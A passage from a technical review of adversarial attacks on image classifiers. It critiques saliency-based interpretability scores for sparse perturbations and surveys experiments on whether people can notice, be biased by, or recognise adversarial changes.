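The 0.65 and 0.77 therefore mean little without the threshold, which Xu and colleagues do not state for the class activation maps. They do plot scores for the adversarial saliency map at thresholds from the 30th to the 90th percentile, where the mask covers 70% down to 10% of the image. The next table shows how the interpretation changes over that range. Its last two columns divide each attack's energy share by the share of the image the mask covers, so 1 means no concentration in the mask.

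| Share of image in mask | Score of an even perturbation | Carlini-Wagner (0.65) | StrAttack (0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The follow-up study used a mask over the top 30%. If the original scores were computed with the same mask, both attacks perturb the highlighted region more heavily than the rest of the image, but only moderately. If the original mask covered half of the image, Carlini-Wagner perturbs the highlighted region less heavily than the rest.

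Sparse perturbations also have a lower baseline than dense ones. With a 30% mask, an attack that changes a single randomly placed block scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.30, compared with 0.55 for an even perturbation. StrAttack's 0.77 is therefore somewhat more impressive than the comparison with an even perturbation suggests. Scoring each perturbation against the map of a different photograph would be a better baseline than either. It would also correct for photographers' tendency to put objects in the middle, which makes almost any two maps overlap there.

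The score also doesn't account for the size of the perturbation. StrAttack's perturbations have a larger L2 norm than Carlini-Wagner's. If the sizes in the earlier comparison apply to these 500 examples, the part outside the highlighted region has an L2 norm of about 0.68 for StrAttack and 0.52 for Carlini-Wagner, so StrAttack's changes there are stronger in total even though there are fewer of them.

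### How much of the score the penalty produces

The group penalty alone could raise StrAttack's score, as the example of a linear classifier shows. The higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that StrAttack finds more meaningful regions.

For such a classifier, Carlini-Wagner changes each block in proportion to the strength of the gradient there. The group penalty subtracts a constant from each block's strength before scaling the result, and sets the block to zero if nothing is left. Suppose an image has ten blocks, the saliency map highlights three of them, and the gradient has strength 1.3 in those three and 1 in the other seven. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation has an energy share of

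$$\frac{3\times1.3^2}{3\times1.3^2+7\times1^2}\approx0.42$$

in the highlighted blocks and scores 0.65. If the group penalty subtracts 0.65 from every block, the strengths become 0.65 and 0.35, the share rises to 60%, and the score is 0.77. These are the two scores that Xu and colleagues report, from one classifier with one gradient. A larger penalty would raise the score to 1, at which point the perturbation would look perfectly interpretable although the gradient was only 30% stronger on the object.

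I chose the example's numbers to match the real difference, so the example doesn't prove that the difference arose this way. But it shows that a gap of this size isn't evidence that the two attacks exploit different features. The informative finding is that the gradient is modestly larger on the highlighted region, which the Carlini-Wagner results already show.

### When the attack and the map share gradients

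The adversarial saliency map creates a further problem. In the version Xu and colleagues use, its value at position $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\frac{\partial Z(x)_y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

wherever raising the input value would increase the target's score and lower the original class's score, and zero everywhere else. The Carlini-Wagner penalty, which StrAttack also uses, initially follows the difference between the same two gradients. The map and the perturbation are thus two ways of combining the same numbers, and they will tend to agree whatever those numbers mean.

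This can happen even when the image has no structure. If every entry of both gradients were independent random noise, and an L2 attack took one step along their difference, a mask over the top 10% of the map would contain about 30% of the perturbation's energy. The score would be about 0.55, compared with 0.32 for an evenly spread perturbation, even though both the map and the perturbation are noise.

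Xu and colleagues found that StrAttack also beat Carlini-Wagner on this map, but they concede that the improvement does not look significant. They point out that StrAttack achieved it while changing far fewer pixels. However, the ten-block example shows that changing fewer blocks can itself raise the score.

Class activation maps depend less directly on the input gradient, because they come from the network's last layers. The follow-up study scored four attacks with CAM, GradCAM++ and RISE maps. GradCAM++ uses gradients to weight the late-layer grids. RISE needs no gradients, because it hides random parts of the image and records how the class score changes.

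Each combination covered 5,000 ImageNet examples. StrAttack scored highest and iterative gradient sign lowest, with Carlini-Wagner and the elastic-net attack between them. The choice of map made little difference, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the large overlap between the masks. The result is good evidence that shared gradients are not the whole explanation. Iterative gradient sign provides a rough baseline because it changes nearly every value by a similar amount, and the other attacks' higher scores suggest that they concentrate on the regions that the network uses.

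All three maps still come from the attacked network. Their agreement with the perturbations shows that attacks tend to change the places on which the network's answer depends, which is close to what an attack has to do to succeed. A stricter test would use a map from a second network with a different architecture. If the perturbation still matched that map, its location would at least reflect something about the photograph that both networks use.

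### Promotion and suppression

The follow-up study also tried to establish what each part of a perturbation does. Xu and colleagues take the finished adversarial image, remove the perturbation from one block at a time, and record two effects. One is how much the score of the original class recovers, $d_0$, and the other is how much the target's score falls, $d_t$. They then compute the promotion-suppression ratio

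$$r=\log_2\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

Suppose removing a block raises the "badger" score by 0.2 and lowers the "computer" score by 0.6. Then $r=\log_2 3\approx1.6$. Xu and colleagues call a block promotion-dominated if $r$ is above 1, suppression-dominated if it is below −1, and balanced in between. This block is therefore promotion-dominated, meaning it mainly promotes "computer".

In the researchers' pictures, suppression-dominated blocks tend to lie where the CAM of the original photograph highlights the true class. In a photograph of a Japanese spaniel that the attack caused the classifier to label a bullfrog, those blocks were on the dog's face. Promotion-dominated blocks tend to lie where the CAM of the altered photograph highlights the target class, and they moved when the researchers changed the target to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer".

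The match with the target's map is weaker evidence than it seems. In the networks used, the score of a class equals the average of its CAM over all positions, plus a constant. An attack that raises the score of "bullfrog" must therefore raise the bullfrog map somewhere, and changing one part of the image mostly affects the map nearby. So the map of the altered photograph highlights the promoting blocks largely because the perturbation in those blocks raised the map there.

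The match with the original class is more informative, because that map exists before the attack. Photographs that contain both objects are also more informative. In one example from the StrAttack paper, the goal was to make the network label a photograph of a pug as "street sign", and the photograph already contained a street sign. Both attacks weakened the evidence in the pug's region and strengthened it in the sign's. Here the location does connect the perturbation with something a person can see, though only in a handful of chosen photographs.

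Xu and colleagues also tested whether an attack can succeed only by suppressing the original class. They restricted StrAttack to the region that the CAM highlighted for that class and used it to get an image of a flatworm classified as a knot. The peak of the distortion map rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They conclude that the original object's region is poorly suited to such an attack, because the perturbation also has to promote the target class, whose evidence is in other parts of the image.

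Some increase was inevitable, since a confined attack can change fewer values. If a linear classifier's gradient were equally strong everywhere, confining an L2 attack to 30% of the positions would multiply the change at each of them by 3.3. The increase here was 4.8-fold, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because StrAttack is not a plain L2 attack. Confining StrAttack to random regions of the same size would have shown how much of the increase was due to the location.

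The direction of the result still makes sense. When Menn and colleagues separated the object from the background, the part of the perturbation on the object did more damage, but their attacks were untargeted and only had to weaken the original class. A targeted attack must also make the model predict a chosen class, and staying on the object can make that harder. Whether a perturbation falls on the object therefore depends partly on the goal the researchers set.

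The study's last experiment applies network dissection to single units inside a ResNet-152. This method matches a unit with a concept, such as "airplane" or "orange", by comparing hand-made labels for thousands of images with where the unit is active. The units most disturbed by an untargeted PGD attack matched concepts better than randomly chosen units did, especially in the deeper layers. In a targeted example that changed the classification from airliner to seashore, late units matched with airplanes became less active and units matched with beaches became more active.

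So a perturbation can have an effect that is describable in ordinary words without looking meaningful itself. Static that activates a "beach" unit has a meaningful effect on the network, but nobody could tell from the static that it has anything to do with beaches.

### Smaller and smaller regions

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) provides evidence against the idea that group sparsity reveals the region that matters. If it did, better sparse attacks should converge on that region, but the paper's attack changed far fewer values than StrAttack. It starts with a heavy penalty on the number of changed values and relaxes the penalty in stages until the label changes. With the largest change held to about 0.05, it altered an average of 2,706 values per ImageNet photograph, compared with 55,410 for StrAttack, though the L2 norm of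 its perturbations was almost twice as large (2.13 against 1.14).

These very sparse perturbations did not always fall on the object. Zhu and colleagues explain that when the attack can choose values individually, it sometimes finds more effective ones in the background. The block version chooses the blocks with the highest total effect, which generally cover the object. It changed 7,711 values in fewer than nine of the 423 blocks on average. Both versions were tested on the same kind of photographs and the same type of network, so the unit of sparsity (single values or blocks) helped determine whether the perturbation fell on the object.

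Zhu and colleagues claim that the block version's perturbations closely match class activation maps (CAMs). They show six photographs and report no score. In five of them, the changes cover what they consider the most distinctive part of the object. The sixth shows a killer whale with its trainer, and they suggest that the network has learned to associate the two. They say the CAM for "killer whale" supports this.

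That photograph is a real case similar to the example of the network that relies on the lawn to recognise dogs. A perturbation on the trainer would count as interpretable under Xu and colleagues' score, and it helps explain the network's mistake, but it does not fall on the object.

### Replacing the map with a box

In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) use the rectangles that people drew around the main objects in ImageNet as their standard. They reject class activation maps because these and other saliency maps have known failure cases. Using the rectangles also avoids the circularity of judging an attack by the network it attacks.

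Their own attack, SAIF, searches for a perturbation and a sparse mask at the same time. To compare it with others, they compute

$$\mathrm{Loc}=\frac{|A\cap S|}{|S|+|A\setminus S|}$$

where $A$ is the set of changed positions and $S$ is the set of positions inside the box. SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks and 0.118 in targeted ones. SparseFool and TSAA, another sparse attack, scored 0.006, and a greedy attack called GreedyFool scored 0.001. Imtiaz and colleagues present this as evidence that SAIF's perturbations correspond better to the distinctive parts of the image.

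The formula mostly measures how much of the box an attack fills. By this measure, fast gradient sign would be twice as interpretable as SAIF. Suppose the box covers a quarter of a 299 by 299 colour image, or about 67,000 values. An attack that changes 2,000 values, all inside the box, scores 0.03. An attack that changes every value in the image scores 0.25, because it fills the box completely.

The reported scores are also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Imtiaz and colleagues give the number of changed values as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another. The score cannot exceed the number of changes divided by the size of the box, even if all the changes fall inside it. A score of 0.126 therefore requires a box of at most 1,600 values for 200 changes, or 16,000 for 2,000 changes, which is 0.6% or 6% of the image. The main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually much larger.

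One possible reason is that SAIF's algorithm limits the sum of the mask's entries, not the number of entries above zero. Each step blends in a new selection of positions, so the mask can cover many more values than the stated limit. If the comparison counted all of these, SAIF would score higher simply because it changed more values than the other methods.

A simple alternative would be to divide the number of changes inside the box by the total number of changes, and compare that with the share of the image the box covers. In the example, an attack that spread its changes evenly across the image would score 0.25, and one that changed only values inside the box would score 1, regardless of how many values each changed. Boxes are still crude outlines, since they include some of the background around the object.

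In SAIF's pictures, the changes concentrated on the face when the attack made a classifier label one animal as another, and usually moved to the body when the target was an inanimate object. Imtiaz and colleagues judged this by eye, but it agrees with the moving blocks in the follow-up study by Xu and colleagues. The location of a sparse perturbation seems to carry some information about the target as well as the original object.

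### A 2025 attack and its authors' caveat

The most recent of these attacks, ATOS, comes from Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. It covers the image with overlapping windows and penalises each one by

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\|\delta_G\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each window's term is 0 if the window is untouched and close to 1 if it is clearly changed. As the attack shrinks $\sigma$, the sum over all windows approaches a count of the changed windows. Since neighbouring windows share pixels, a compact patch touches fewer windows than scattered dots do, so the penalty favours compact patches.

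On a ResNet-152, untargeted ATOS changed an average of 1,342 pixels per ImageNet photograph, compared with 9,324 for StrAttack. It also had higher interpretability scores than StrAttack on every model that Heshmati and colleagues tested. But they computed the score only with the adversarial saliency map, which shares its gradients with targeted attacks, and ATOS is by design better at confining its changes to a few places. Both of these factors would raise the score even if the perturbation depicted nothing.

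For ordinary models, Heshmati and colleagues observe that the perturbations lie only partly on the object. They say that the attack reflects how the model processes the image and is not meant to be meaningful to the human eye. In one of their examples, the attack made a vision transformer label a chickadee as a vacuum cleaner. The perturbations followed the network's patch grid even in versions of the attack that had no penalty on groups, so part of their shape came from the network's architecture and was unrelated to chickadees or vacuum cleaners.

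They make a stronger claim about robust models, that ATOS replaces key regions of the original object with features of the target. Their evidence is a figure showing two photographs attacked on two robust networks. On the same networks, they found one rival attack's perturbations noise-like and judged StrAttack's changes to a photograph of a slug not meaningful. Robust training therefore does not make every attack's perturbations meaningful, at least in their judgement. They report no test in which other people looked at the pictures.

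### Location and content

Even a perfect saliency map could not show that a perturbation is recognisable, because the interpretability score depends only on how strong the perturbation is inside and outside the mask. Shuffling the values inside the mask, or reversing the sign of every second one, would leave the score unchanged but destroy any picture in the perturbation, and the attack would most likely fail too.

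Class activation maps are also too coarse to show shapes. Inception-v3 computes its map on an 8 by 8 grid, and each cell corresponds to about 37 by 37 pixels of the photograph. The map can separate a dog's head from the lawn, but it can't show whether a perturbation on the head looks like an ear or a patch of speckle.

The StrAttack paper does make some claims about the content of its perturbations. Besides the unicycle frame on the ostrich, it describes a handwritten 4 that the attack turned into a 3, where the strongest changes traced the shape of a 3. The digit is more convincing because its blocks are only two pixels wide and turning a 4 into a 3 requires particular strokes. The unicycle appears only in a heat map of block strengths, whose 23 by 23 grid is too coarse to show spokes or a saddle.

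Saliency maps can also misrepresent the network's behavior. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that built adversarial images which changed the predicted label but left the CAM for that prediction looking normal. They reply that inspecting the maps for both the original and the target class would make this deception harder. That is plausible, but a single map can still look normal when the network's answer is wrong, so a perturbation's agreement with one map is weak support for any explanation of the error.

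A perturbation with a low score can also be meaningful. If a targeted attack added a faint but complete unicycle to the empty sky beside the ostrich, the perturbation could be recognisable and predictive, but its score under the CAM for "ostrich" would be close to zero.

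## Whether people can recognise what adversarial changes depict

Software can measure where a perturbation falls, but testing whether people can recognise what it depicts requires human participants. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2018, almost always with whole altered images rather than perturbations alone. The experiments measure three abilities that are easy to confuse.

An adversarial change is recognisable only if people can name what it depicts, which is different from noticing it or being biased by it. Suppose again that an attack has made a network label a photograph of a dog as "cat". Viewers can name what the change depicts if they can look at it and say that it shows a cat. They notice the change if they can tell that someone has tampered with the photograph. It biases them if it makes them answer "cat" more often, whether or not they know why. Heavy static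 on the dog would be easy to notice without looking like anything, and a change too faint to notice could still lead to a few more "cat" answers.

### Noticing a change

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how noticeable the changes from four attacks on vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures) are. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack, all with an L-infinity limit of 16 brightness steps. The researchers told them that half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from M-Attack.

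In fact, all 40 images were altered, and everyone had to pick 20, so the four rates would average 50% whatever people saw. M-Attack's 30% rate therefore doesn't mean that 70% of its images would pass as untouched. The study still ranks the attacks, and it suggests that perturbations with the same L-infinity limit can differ a lot in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants what the changes looked like, so we can't tell whether someone picked an image because of a faint animal in the sky or because of plain speckle.

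### Small biases towards the target

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations that people could notice also affected their answers. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers designed the perturbations, which had an L-infinity norm of 32 brightness steps, to fool ten networks at once, and gave the networks a layer that imitates the blurring in the eye.

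People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on clean ones. To test whether this was only because the perturbations degraded the pictures, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbations upside down, which preserves their size and texture but breaks their alignment with the photograph. People made more mistakes when the perturbations were the right way up than when they were upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that includes the same data, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for this difference. By comparison, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that the researchers had not used to make them.

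An aligned perturbation might also hide the parts of the photograph that distinguish a dog from a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that this could explain some of the effect. Fifty other people who classified the cats and dogs without a time limit got 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls wrong.

Another of the 2018 tests is harder to explain by saying that the perturbation hides parts of the object. Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choice was "cat" or "dog". With a slightly larger perturbation of 40 steps, people chose the target answer more than half the time for all three pairs of animals or vegetables. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

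Veerabadran and colleagues, whose research Elsayed and Mozer described in 2024, then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, with L-infinity limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, for example, they might see two versions of an omelette photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People picked the version that matched the question about 56% of the time across the four sizes, compared with 50% for guessing. At the smallest size, people picked the matching version 52% of the time, while a network not used in the attack picked it 85.3% of the time.

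People's answers to the same pair changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted version. But when they classified single altered images, they made few errors even at 16 steps. So a perturbation can make an omelette look slightly more cat-like in a comparison without making people think it is a cat.

In a further experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations of up to 16 steps, some with convolutional networks and others with vision transformers, and asked 396 people which images looked more like the target. Participants chose the transformers' images roughly 60% of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges and tended to follow edges already in the photograph, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. Part of the bias may therefore come from changes to the contours of the original object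 rather than from a faint picture of the target.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. The first seven experiments had 200 people each, and the eighth had 400. More than half of the experiments used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or static that other researchers had made from scratch to get a confident label from a network. One was an orange-yellow blob that the network called a bagel. These images have no original photograph, so there is no perturbation to measure.

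The remaining experiments used handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with about 2% of their pixels changed by a conspicuous patch near the border, and images of 3D objects with an adversarial texture over their surface.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants chose the machine's label more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure reveals little about how often participants agreed with the machine. With 48 labels and 48 images, two matches were enough to count as agreement, and they calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass. They therefore computed the average share of images for which participants chose the machine's label, shown in the fourth column below.

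| Images | Options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns made from scratch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| The same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
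| Static made from scratch | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 3D objects with altered texture | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

People did better than chance in every experiment. But in the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants included in the analysis agreed with the machine on at least half of the images.

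Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour and rough shape, so they varied the wrong labels. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each, so chance was 25%. With random wrong labels, 100 people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. With wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the picture, another 100 people chose it 28.5% of the time. For example, the wrong labels for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

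This test was deliberately hard because the researchers used their own judgement to pick alternative labels that suited each picture. But the network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which included those alternatives. In a similar test with 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label, people scored slightly below chance. The other labels apparently fitted those pictures at least as well as the networks' label did.

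### How people can beat chance without naming the picture

Suppose a picture fits a share $q$ of all labels, including the machine's. If people see $k$ labels, the machine's and $k-1$ random ones, and guess among those that fit, they choose the machine's label with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^k}{kq}$$

Suppose a picture meant to show a volcano looks only like an orange curve, and that such a curve fits 10% of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. People who guess among the labels that fit would be right 95% of the time when choosing between two labels, and 21% of the time when choosing from 48, if the wrong labels are picked at random. With four labels that all fit the curve, they would score 25%, which is chance. If they had to guess among all the ImageNet labels that fit, they would say "volcano" 1% of the time. Someone could therefore score 95% on the two-label test without recognising a volcano.

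Under this model, some patterns must also have been much more specific than others. People scored 74.2% with two labels, as expected if each pattern fits about half of the labels, but they would then have scored only 4% with 48 labels, and they scored 10%. Dujmović and colleagues found similar variation when they looked at single images. One pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence, while agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48. People could probably name a few of these pictures without help, but Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the targets without some idea of the options.

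The small biases have a different explanation, because the label options in those experiments were the same for both versions of a photograph. If people saw the target in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest, they would choose it 52% of the time. They would also choose it 52% of the time if they never saw it but every perturbation tipped their judgement slightly towards it. The choices alone can't show which happened.

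This small effect is statistically reliable because the experiment was large. Each participant made 96 choices, apart from a few attention checks. If these were evenly divided among the four sizes, there were about 9,300 choices at the smallest size, and guessing would typically give a result within about half a percentage point of 50%. The 2-point excess is unlikely to be luck, even if no participant felt any pull towards the target.

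### Changes that people do recognise

People's answers change far more when the perturbation comes from a robust model than when it comes from an ordinary one. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online and showed them each image for 200 milliseconds. Participants then chose from nine kinds of animal, so chance was about 11%. The researchers made the perturbations with PGD, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it. Most perturbations had an L2 limit of 30 or less. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of size 30 changes each value by about 20 brightness steps if spread evenly, and is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

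At the limit of 30, untargeted changes from a robust model led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. With targeted changes, they chose the target 60% of the time. Changes from the ordinary network had almost no effect at the same limit, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target had almost none either. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on people seeing the image only very briefly.

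With nine options, a slight leaning could hardly produce 60%, so people evidently saw the target in many of the images. However, they judged the whole image, and the original photograph may have helped. For example, an attack that turns a dog into a cat can reuse the dog's fur, eyes and pose.

Gaziv and colleagues also started from images of pure noise, where anything recognisable has to come from the perturbation. People chose the target class 70% of the time, although the researchers say the results were often unconvincing for some classes. This test comes close to asking people what a perturbation depicts, and it shows that perturbations from a robust model can be recognisable, at least when they are large and people choose from a short list of answers.

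### What carries over to minimal-norm perturbations

Minimal-norm perturbations are usually much smaller than the ones in these experiments. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations in the StrAttack comparison averaged about a fifth of a brightness step per changed value. The smallest changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested could reach 2 steps per value, and those of Elsayed and colleagues could reach 32. If changes of up to 2 steps shift people's choices by only 2 percentage points, changes averaging a fifth of a step probably have no measurable effect.

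In a well-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda until a network called it a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone similarly doubt that people could see a gibbon in it, even in a forced choice, and note that such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. They suggest that people may miss the gibbon because of the limits of eyes and screens, rather than because people and networks recognise objects differently. Amplifying the perturbation and showing it on its own would remove those limits. Elsayed and colleagues state that people see no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even when it is magnified, but they did not test this. Menn and colleagues had people label amplified perturbations, but only ones averaged over 270 networks.

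The number of networks also matters, because a minimal-norm attack normally has to fool only one. Veerabadran and colleagues used six in their main experiments and required the changes to survive rotation, scaling and shifting. In an informal example, Elsayed and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, and the result looked markedly less dog-like as they went from ten networks to one. The small biases may therefore depend on patterns that a single-network perturbation contains only weakly.

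The altered digits are probably the closest case in these studies to a minimal-norm perturbation, because the attack left most pixels unchanged. People chose the machine's label for 16% of them, compared with 11.1% by chance, even though digits are an easier case than photographs.

For photographs, the best evidence about a single ordinary network comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who found a near-zero effect at an L2 limit of 30. A perturbation that large is easily visible, so poor visibility can't explain the result. But the photograph also draws viewers' attention, and someone who sees a vivid dog with a faint cat over it will probably still answer "dog".

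Dujmović and colleagues avoided that competition by starting from random pixels and altering them until one of two ordinary networks, AlexNet or ResNet-18, confidently assigned the intended label. People saw three of these images and picked the one that best matched a given class. They scored at chance and didn't do reliably better on any single image. Random pixels can hide a faint shape, so this doesn't prove that the changes depicted nothing. But when Gaziv and colleagues started from noise and used a robust model, people picked the target out of nine options 70% of the time.
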